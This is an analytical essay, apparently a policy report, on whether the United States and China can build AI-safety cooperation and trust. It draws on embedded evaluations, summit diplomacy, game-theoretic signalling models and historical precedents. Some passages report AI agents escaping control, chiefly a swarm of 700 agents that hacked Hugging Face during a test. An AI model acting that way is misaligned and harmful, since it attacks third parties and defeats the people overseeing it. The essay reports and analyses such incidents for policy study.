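American AI companies have only recently begun to show this kind of information to outsiders from their own country. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. For a pilot study described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR, an American nonprofit that also evaluates models, access to their most capable internal models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

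On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team wider access, much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is what a rival government would most like to know. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment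 on METR's word, much as a government would with a third-party monitor. American readers may do so, but Beijing is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American lab.

OpenAI moved more cautiously, announcing pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In the Apollo Research pilot, six people will spend four months inside the company with access to agreed areas, and may publicly explain the limits on their work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot is a six-week project on OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

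Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. American companies have not yet settled these questions for evaluators they chose themselves, and American and Chinese negotiators would have to settle them for inspectors from a rival state.

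## Whether a shared danger from AI can bring rivals together

Washington and Beijing would have more reason to let in each other's inspectors if both feared AI more than they feared each other. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that some AI risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Sun Chenghao suggests there that facing these risks together could turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". The argument has four steps:

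1. Advanced AI could escape human control, or help terrorists carry out attacks that only states could manage before.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Neither power can prevent it alone.
4. Both therefore gain from treating the other as a partner.

### How far the premises hold

The evidence that AI can escape control became much stronger in 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident began during a test and ended without a catastrophe, so it shows that agents can escape control but not how much damage they would do. Experts still disagree widely about the potential damage. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance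 of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%, and analysts who disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

Harm from AI would also cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was made in San Francisco or Shenzhen. But the United States and China are not equally exposed. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their systems first, and did not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Chinese users benefit when a company fixes software they use, but nobody was using Mythos to search China's own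 systems for flaws on China's behalf.

The claim that neither country can prevent the harm alone is partly true. The United States cannot supervise a Chinese lab, or recall a Chinese open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and China cannot stop an American company's agents from escaping. But each government can do a lot by itself. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to act in "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each would test and secure its own models because it feared its own accidents, and would tell the other what it had learned. They give the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since each country had reasons beyond the other's promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons.

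The conclusion is the weakest step, because two countries can work together against a danger and still expect to fight each other. Sun told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system for AI incidents does not require strategic trust, only that both sides admit they are vulnerable. That makes the system easier to set up, but setting it up would therefore not be evidence of trust.

### What common enemies have done before

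Adler and Barnett report that Deutsch considered war or a common threat "a sufficient or necessary condition" for generating an interest in a security community. Such an interest falls far short of a community, and two historical cases cast doubt on even this limited claim. Argentina and Brazil made a lasting peace without a common military enemy, so a threat does not seem necessary. The alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War suggests that a threat is not sufficient either.

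Adler and Barnett treat an outside threat as one of several possible triggers for a security community, and do not expect it to create trust or a shared identity by itself. They think the hope of a common future may do as much as a common threat to make people want such a community.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in aid, including several hundred thousand trucks and jeeps. The two countries coordinated their strategy at summits and founded the United Nations together. But the United States and Britain developed the atomic bomb without telling Moscow, while Soviet spies inside the project copied its secrets. Stalin already knew about the bomb when President Harry Truman hinted at it to him in July 1945.

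Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union did not last long without that common enemy. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested a copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four months after the United States and its allies signed the treaty that created NATO. *Why NATO Endures* describes the members of earlier alliances as seeing one another as "temporary accomplices and future rivals". That description fits the wartime allies well, because they cooperated on an enormous scale without either government changing its mind about what the other wanted.

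A shared danger from AI might hold rivals together for longer than the war against Germany did, because no surrender would end it. But cooperation would be harder, because the AI that frightens each government comes largely from its rival's laboratories and its own, whereas neither wartime ally was building the German army. Any limit on the danger would therefore also limit somebody's power. The danger of nuclear war is a closer precedent, since the superpowers created it themselves and it lasted throughout the Cold War. Fear of it helped produce a hotline and several treaties, but each superpower went on aiming missiles at the other.

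### How Mythos revived the talks

The link between Mythos and the revival of official AI talks comes from a few news reports in May 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the US and Chinese governments were considering talks, but Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (*US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports*, 2026). At a press briefing the next day, China's foreign ministry said it had "no information available", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

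The Los Angeles Times then reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that officials attributed the quiet discussions about an emergency channel to alarm in both capitals over Mythos. A meeting with the heads of large American banks about their vulnerabilities had shaken Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two days later Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that White House officials considered a channel with China essential to avoid conflicts over the use of systems like Mythos.

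These accounts explain Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks and that it had shown little interest until that spring. Chinese experts had been asking for talks before Mythos was publicly known. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in January a scholar at a Chinese state academy called for reviving the official dialogue, and that in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

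Mythos did alarm Beijing, but for a different reason. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) relays an August Bloomberg report that Chinese officials saw Mythos and similar American models as possible offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic refused to let China use them for ordinary purposes. Bessent's stated concern was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Beijing was worried about the United States, so the two governments did not quite see the shared danger that the argument needs.

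### Escaped agents and mistaken attacks

An escaped agent comes closer to being a common danger, since no government wants one. The attack on Hugging Face even led to some accidental cooperation. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the team used an open Chinese model instead. Xiao (2026) identifies the developer as Z.ai in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

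Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is more worried about an incident that crosses from one rival country into the other. If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen a skilful, coordinated intrusion from an American company's systems and had little time to find out whether anyone had ordered it. A government that distrusts its rival is more likely to mistake such an accident for an attack, and retaliating would give the rival good reason to distrust it in turn.

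This gives both governments a reason to cooperate even if they think AI will never threaten humanity as a whole. An accident could start a conflict between them, and each can reduce that danger by helping the other to recognise accidents. But the danger exists only because they regard each other as likely attackers. If a British company's agents broke into a Canadian hospital, the Canadian government would be angry, but it would not wonder whether Britain had begun a war.

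### What Xi and Trump have said

Xi Jinping has spoken more readily than Donald Trump about controlling AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the White House summit on 24 September, he said China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the summit as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

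Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg notes that Trump's Treasury secretary was meanwhile proposing a formal alert channel to China, so Trump's public statements are a poor guide to what his officials will discuss.

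Xi's statements are also an imperfect guide. They commit China to nothing specific, and a country that is behind in AI gives up less by making them than the leading country would. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and one of Xi's main requests at the September summit was looser American chip controls. Xi can sincerely want humans to control AI and still oppose every American proposal for doing so.

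### Danger as a reason to race

A government that accepts every warning about AI may conclude that if somebody is going to build such a dangerous technology, its own country should do it first. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay, but Lim and Kok note that he also described China taking the lead as a serious threat to everyone, including Americans. Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In May Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

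A simple calculation shows when the danger favours restraint. Suppose the leading country expects to win if it races. Winning is worth 10 to it, losing costs it 10, and a catastrophe would cost it *D*. It thinks its own project would cause a catastrophe with probability *a*, and its rival's with probability *b*. If it holds back, there is a chance *q* that its rival does the same, in which case nothing is gained or lost. Racing is then worth 10 − *aD*, and holding back is worth −(1 − *q*)(*bD* + 10). Holding back is better only if

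*q* > 1 − (*aD* − 10) / (*bD* + 10).

| Cost of a catastrophe | Risk from its own project | Risk from the rival's | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 200 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 57% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If a government thinks its own labs are as dangerous as its rival's, a worse catastrophe makes restraint much easier. If it thinks its own labs are half as dangerous, it needs more than 50% confidence in its rival however terrible the catastrophe, and if it thinks they are a tenth as dangerous, it needs more than 90%. Warnings that AI could kill everyone will therefore do little to persuade a government to show restraint if it considers its own engineers careful and the other side's reckless. According to a column in Jewish World Review,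 Americans often view China itself as the AI safety threat.

A government may also regard its rival's warnings as a trick. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the Geneva talks in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. A week before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the Communist Party's main journal accused Western countries of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against China. On the American side, Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in artificial general intelligence as it says. Others told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing might use its position behind the United States to win concessions, as they believe it did when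 it joined the World Trade Organization.

### Whether the objection can be answered

The best reply to the case for racing is that winning gives no protection against an AI that its own makers cannot control. The incidents of 2026 should have raised *a* for the United States, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Some of the people building AI have drawn this conclusion. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI, where he is chief executive, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Both companies gave something up by slowing, so these decisions are better evidence of fear than a speech would be. But Trump played down the need to slow, and Beijing has little reason to read a company's caution as a sign of what Washington intends.

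MacCarthy and Schonander propose a dialogue that could reduce the suspicion of a trap. The two sides would exchange methods without asking each other for anything. The talks would exclude export controls and put no pressure on China to restrict its open models. Each country would then have less reason to suspect the other of plotting to slow it down. But such talks could not limit what either country builds, and Chinese negotiators would have to stop raising export controls, which matter more to them than almost anything else on the AI agenda.

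There are signs that Beijing takes the danger from AI more seriously than it did, but in 2026, at least, this did not make Beijing and Washington less afraid of each other. Sullivan thinks Beijing's sense of urgency has risen since 2024, and Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about safety and artificial general intelligence. But Xiao also finds that mistrust has grown and has spread to AI security itself. Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. A Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

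### Telling cooperation from a change of mind

Rivals can work together for years to reduce a danger without changing how they see each other. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine to the World Health Organization's smallpox campaign, which an American doctor directed from 1967. The campaign eradicated the disease, but during the same years the Soviet military was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

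Rivals could likewise set up alert channels, share testing methods and issue joint statements while still planning for war. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition. If the rivals came to see each other differently, they would make different assumptions when something went wrong. After an intrusion from an American lab, for example, Chinese officials might first treat it as an accident and ask for help, rather than prepare to retaliate. Their first reaction would be more informative than their use of the hotline, since a frightened enemy would use it too.

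Another sign would be a government helping to fix flaws in its rival's software. A state that expects a war wants to keep some of those flaws available to exploit, so reporting a flaw means giving up a weapon. If Washington let Chinese banks and hospitals learn what flaws Mythos could find in their systems, giving up those weapons would signal that it did not plan to attack them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote an analyst who calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in the United States, and they would leave it off the agenda.

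A smaller step might be possible. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that before the talks, American officials suggested that labs in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The labs could begin with flaws in software that both countries use, because warning the other side about these also protects the sender. Warning a rival about flaws that affect only the rival would be much stronger evidence of a change of mind.

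## Trust, compatible values and a common identity

If the United States told Chinese banks about flaws that exist only in Chinese software, Chinese officials would have to decide what the warning revealed about American motives. Their answer would depend on what they already believed about those motives and on how likely a hostile government would be to send the same warning. Hotlines and inspections can work even if officials never settle this question, but a security community in Adler and Barnett's sense can't work unless they do.

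### Trust as a belief and trust as a bond

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account, one state trusts another if it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Trust in this sense is a matter of degree, and a government can revise it as evidence arrives.

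Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham thinks such calculation is not really trust. He cites the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that people with a selfish reason to play fair will do so only until they find a better reason not to. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Wheeler describes a bond that can form between leaders who meet face to face. Each must recognize that the other may be arming out of fear. They may then come to care about each other's security, and in the deepest form of the bond they stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

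Wheeler's own evidence shows that this is rare. In *Roundtable XI-4*, a debate on his book, Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) note that only one of his three main cases, Mikhail Gorbachev's dealings with American presidents, produced both a bond and an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other in Lahore in 1999, but Pakistan's military leaders wrecked the effort. Even President George H. W. Bush, who liked Gorbachev, kept weighing the risk that he would use force in the Baltic republics.

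Janice Stein objects that enemies can make peace without any such bond. Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, yet their countries' 1979 treaty has lasted for more than forty years. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un spoke of a "very special bond" but reached no nuclear agreement. Wheeler replies that Begin misread Sadat's intentions until the Americans mediated, and that Trump or Kim may have been faking it. Keren Yarhi-Milo points out that Wheeler does not explain how trust spreads from two leaders to their bureaucracies, armies and publics, which is a harder criticism to answer.

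Adler and Barnett use "trust" to mean a judgment that whole societies and their officials form over years of experience, something more durable than warm language between leaders. The difference matters for Washington and Beijing because the warmest language has come from the two presidents, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### How much a signal can change a rival's mind

Kydd's kind of trust is easier to analyse with numbers. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back on AI or race ahead. A trustworthy state values the results as follows:

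| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *t* is the chance that the rival will also hold back, restraint is worth 4*t* and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). Restraint is better only if *t* is above two thirds. A hostile state would prefer exploiting its rival's restraint to joint restraint, so it would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

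Now suppose one state starts out thinking there is only a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy. The other takes some costly step that 90% of trustworthy states would take, but only 30% of hostile ones. The chance that it is trustworthy is then

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

A second signal of the same quality raises this estimate to 69%, just above the two thirds needed to make restraint worthwhile. If 80% of hostile states would also send such a signal, the first one would raise the estimate only to 22%, and it would take eighteen to pass two thirds. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and at that rate, with one such signal per meeting, eighteen would take four and a half years.

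A missed signal counts against a state more than a sent one counts in its favor. Trustworthy states fail to send the strong signal only 10% of the time, compared with 70% for hostile ones, so a single failure would take the estimate from 69% back to 24%. The calculation also assumes that each signal is separate evidence, but two pledges a government made for the same trade deal should count as little more than one.

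A state needs even more confidence before it holds back, because a trustworthy rival may still race if it doubts that its restraint will be returned. A state that is 69% sure that its rival is trustworthy would also have to be more than 96% sure that a trustworthy rival trusted it enough to hold back.

Kydd was nevertheless optimistic. In his model, being exploited hurts a trustworthy state and a hostile one equally, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating. So there should always be stakes low enough for a trustworthy state to risk but high enough that a hostile one would rather cheat immediately. States that trust each other less have to start with smaller stakes.

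In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this on 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They secretly assigned each player a trustworthy or hostile set of payoffs, and told both players the odds that the other was trustworthy. Each pair then played two rounds for small sums of money. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, so cooperation revealed little. At the highest stakes the share was nearly 85%, but trustworthy players were often too afraid to cooperate. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted.

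But when players started with only a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar provide weak evidence about how governments with nuclear weapons would behave. Still, the experiment was designed to test the theory under favourable conditions, and low initial trust reduced cooperation far more than the theory predicts.

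Strict reciprocity can also make motives harder to judge. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that when a state always responds in kind, even hostile rivals have a strong reason to cooperate, so a rival's cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. In the exchange of chip licences for rare earths, each government would immediately lose something if it stopped complying, so neither learns much about the other's motives from its compliance.

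Gorbachev took steps that a hostile leader would have found much harder to justify. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by half a million troops. He had also freed dissidents and later let more Soviet Jews emigrate. These domestic changes reassured Western governments without exposing the Soviet Union to attack, so a fearful government might find such steps easier than disarmament. A government could also regulate its own AI labs safely, but because a hostile government might do the same just to avoid accidents, limits on its own military or secret police would reveal more about its intentions.

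### Which AI measures would be costly enough

In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divided costly signals about AI into four kinds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how well these could show that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. The table combines examples from both.

| Kind of cost | Example | Why a hostile state might accept it |
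| --- | --- | --- |
| A penalty for breaking a promise | A public pledge, or a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters may forgive a broken promise that benefits them |
| Money or effort spent now | Facilities for testing AI models | It buys time while the state is still vulnerable |
| A continuing expense | Regular accounting for the chips in data centres | It also buys time |
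| A deposit returned for good behaviour | AI chips kept in a third country that could seize or destroy them | Winning may be worth more than the chips |

The second and third kinds are weak because a hostile state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before its lead is complete. It would therefore pay for the testing facilities and wait. A deposit is more promising because the state loses it only by breaking the promise. The United States could leave chips in another country indefinitely because it could keep using them remotely.

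Chinese companies had to keep most of their H200 chips outside the mainland, which partly resembles a deposit made to signal restraint. But the United States imposed that condition, so it is not evidence of Chinese restraint. A deposit has to be voluntary to work as a signal, and neither government has offered one.

Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This would be easy to do, but engineers could reverse it later by retraining the model. A law on war powers would be harder to reverse, but it would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, and a swift AI attack might meet neither condition. China's legislature does not constrain its leaders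 in this way, so Beijing would need a different signal.

Intentions can also change after a state has signalled them. If a trustworthy government has a 10% chance of turning hostile within a year, a rival that was 69% sure the government was trustworthy should, without new evidence, be only 62% sure a year later, which is below the two-thirds threshold. American elections make this risk obvious, but Chinese leaders can change their minds too. Regular talks help by giving each side fresh evidence of the other's intentions.

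Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases. Beijing may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Given these doubts, American restraint would only have to reduce Beijing's fear enough to make a preventive attack unattractive.

### Whether both states have to be democracies

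Trust would be easier if the two governments wanted compatible things. Deutsch required compatible values only where they affect political decisions, so Americans and Chinese could disagree about religion or family life but would have to agree at least that neither country may use force to change the other's political system.

Many scholars argue that a security community also requires democracy. Koschut sets out two reasons. First, citizens of democracies are used to settling disputes by compromise, expect their governments to do the same abroad, and recognise other democracies as like-minded. Second, democratic leaders need broad support for a war, and their open politics let outsiders see one coming. Adler and Barnett add that liberal societies have many independent groups that can form ties across borders. In an autocracy, the government usually controls such ties and can end them.

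The case against requiring democracy starts with Deutsch, who did not tie his "main values" to any type of government. Koschut's Sino-Soviet case suggests that shared ideology and pressure from party elites can partly substitute for shared democracy, though he accepts that democracy helps and that autocratic communities have probably been less lasting. The United States and China would have to form a security community despite having opposite political systems.

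ASEAN is a closer comparison because its members include democracies, one-party states and an absolute monarchy. Amitav Acharya, the scholar most associated with the case for ASEAN, argued that it was becoming a security community through its own rules, which require members to stay out of each other's domestic affairs, avoid using force, decide by consensus and put off disputes they cannot settle. Adler and Barnett suggest that a shared commitment to economic development might support a security community in Southeast Asia, as liberalism did in the West.

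Critics of this view include Michael Leifer, who thought the balance of power explained more of the region's peace than ASEAN's rules did, and David Martin Jones and Michael Smith, who called ASEAN an "imitation community". The rule against interference can prolong quarrels as well as calm them. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days with artillery, rockets and Thai fighter jets, and they fought again in December.

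Adler and Barnett are inconsistent about whether a war between members shows that a security community has ended. In their main text, they call such a war "compelling evidence" that the community has ceased to exist. In a footnote, they allow that two members might fight without ending it, since murders happen within communities too. The stricter reading seems better for Thailand and Cambodia, because a peace that has failed repeatedly on the same border is not dependable. But the five states that founded ASEAN in 1967 have not fought a war with one another since. Their record suggests that different kinds of government can keep the peace for decades if they leave each other's regimes alone, though some of these states have continued to arm with their neighbours in mind.

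### What each government wants AI to do

Leaving each other's regimes alone is difficult when both governments think AI will affect who rules and how. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that ChatGPT made Beijing fear for its ideological and regime security, as well as fear falling behind. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Each government therefore treats the political content of the other's models as a danger.

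CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from a Washington think tank, compares the two countries in four areas. It rates the potential for cooperation as follows:

- Rules for AI in war: low, although both countries have some influence over them.
- AI and state power, including surveillance and censorship: negligible.
- Genetic engineering and other bioethics: low.
- Catastrophic risks: medium-low, the best of the four.

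These ratings are one institution's judgment, but the talks that began in 2026 fit them fairly well. The two governments have focused on dangerous models and incidents, not domestic surveillance. Deutsch's condition allows this as long as surveillance at home does not affect decisions about war. But many Americans regard Chinese AI surveillance as a threat to freedom elsewhere, while Beijing sees American efforts to spread democratic technology as a threat to its rule.

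CNAS concludes that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority" guided by democratic values. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a related proposal that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, deny adversaries the chips they would need, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped opposing it. A democratic lead could be safer than an even race if democracies rarely fight each other and an autocracy might use superior AI to dominate its neighbours.

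However, the proposal rejects the value that Washington and Beijing would most need to share, because China would have to accept permanent inferiority to a coalition that considers China's political system a reason to keep it inferior. Belfield, who proposed a US-led allied AI project, thinks its members are unlikely to invite adversaries to join and accepts that those left out could feel threatened. He suggests that the project could become the main site for verification, which might make an agreement easier to enforce but would not make China a member.

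CSET warns that American signals about "democratic AI" could also alienate partners with other values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Beijing makes a similar argument, saying it opposes dividing AI development along ideological lines. Its own requirement that models promote its official ideology weakens that complaint, but other countries may still find it persuasive.

### Public opinion and a common story

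Surveys in the United States and China show hostility easing from a high level. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China. A third called it an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. In a Tsinghua University survey the same year, Chinese respondents rated the United States about 2.4 out of 5, up from about 1.9 in 2024. Both surveys predate the summits of 2026, and people in China may answer such questions cautiously. The surveys also measure how much people like the other country, whereas Deutsch wanted to know whether people expected war. American opinion shifted by nine percentage points in one year, which suggests that it could shift back just as quickly.

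Fear of AI is a weak basis for a common identity, at least among the public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

Adler and Barnett look for a common identity by asking whether two peoples place themselves in the same story. The most familiar story about the United States and China is now a race. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that this story leads each side to see even the other's precautions as attempts to gain an advantage. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao describes a "profound deficit of trust" and recommends joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and agreed terms for AI risks. Xiao hopes these measures could rebuild enough trust to manage danger, a modest goal that suits the evidence.

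R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI for seven years, is no more optimistic about trust. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He was describing the two governments, and participants may well trust one another more than their governments do. But after seven years of meetings, any such trust has evidently not spread to official policy. Yarhi-Milo found the same gap in Wheeler's theory.

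### Greenland and the expectation of peace inside NATO

The United States and Denmark had nearly all the ties that Washington and Beijing lack. Both are democracies, they have been allies since 1949, and Danish soldiers fought beside Americans in Afghanistan. Yet in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out military force to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States no longer excluded using force even against allies. Denmark and Canada both came to include the United States in their worst-case scenarios.

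The dispute worsened in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent soldiers to Greenland. He soon withdrew the threat and said he would not use force, but he repeated his demand for Greenland around the NATO summit in July. Deccan Chronicle's *Denmark PM Vows To Defend Greenland From USA During NATO Summit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen hoped "all, including all allies" would respect Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Enstrøm's *Trumps krav om Grønland udstiller Europas sårbarhed* (2026) quotes an expert who thought Trump had succeeded if his aim was to create doubt about support for Denmark.

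Diplomacy then produced an agreement. Trump said on 18 September that it gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland". The Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026) compares this claim with the text the White House published four days later. The text reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination, gives American forces access under agreed procedures, and bars countries outside NATO from building military installations unless the parties agree otherwise. The agreement has no end date and takes effect only after the necessary parliamentary procedures. Eye on the Arctic's *Trump's push to acquire Greenland almost broke NATO* (2026) says European allies hoped the deal would close "one of the most dangerous chapters in transatlantic relations".

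Kydd's logic helps to explain how peace could survive while trust broke down. Suppose Denmark was 99% sure that the United States would never attack it, then heard a threat that a hostile American government would make 90% of the time and a peaceful one 5% of the time. Denmark should now be about 85% sure. That is still enough for it to keep negotiating and stay in the alliance, but not enough for it to stop preparing for an attack, which Deutsch's definition requires it to do.

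A security community can therefore weaken even when its members are democracies with a long alliance and a common enemy. But those ties may also have helped contain the dispute over Greenland. European governments resisted together, members of Congress objected, and the two sides agreed on a text that left Greenland's status unchanged. Washington and Beijing would have fewer such restraints if one of them made a comparable threat.

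In *The Greenland-USA Conflict*, Jonassen (2026) reports that David Balton, an American researcher, was optimistic about future relations. Aaja Chemnitz, a Greenlandic politician, said that "America broke our trust" and that Americans would have to rebuild it. The agreement is only a modest start on rebuilding that trust. An American government that still wanted the island would have disliked reaffirming Danish sovereignty but gladly accepted military access with no end date.

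## Rapid shifts in power and the dispute over Taiwan

Denmark has to judge what American governments want, but it knows roughly how strong the United States will be, since American forces could have taken Greenland at any time since the Second World War. Washington and Beijing face a harder judgment, because each has to predict how its rival would behave after a few years of AI progress had made that rival much stronger. Even a government with no aggressive plans today may be unable to reassure the other about how it would behave then.

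### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when both would do better to agree on the terms a war would produce without fighting it. One of his answers was that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate. Another was the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war are commitment problems, usually triggered by a large, rapid shift in power.

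Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each of them 0.2, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is in decline but would win a war today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

If the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.1 in the second period, the rising state can offer it the whole prize today, worth 1, but will have no reason to offer anything later, because by then the declining state would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.0, less than attacking now, so the declining state attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.5, it can still threaten a second-period war worth 0.3 (0.5 minus 0.2 in losses from fighting), and the rising state has to offer it at least that much. Waiting is then worth up to 1.3, and peace holds.

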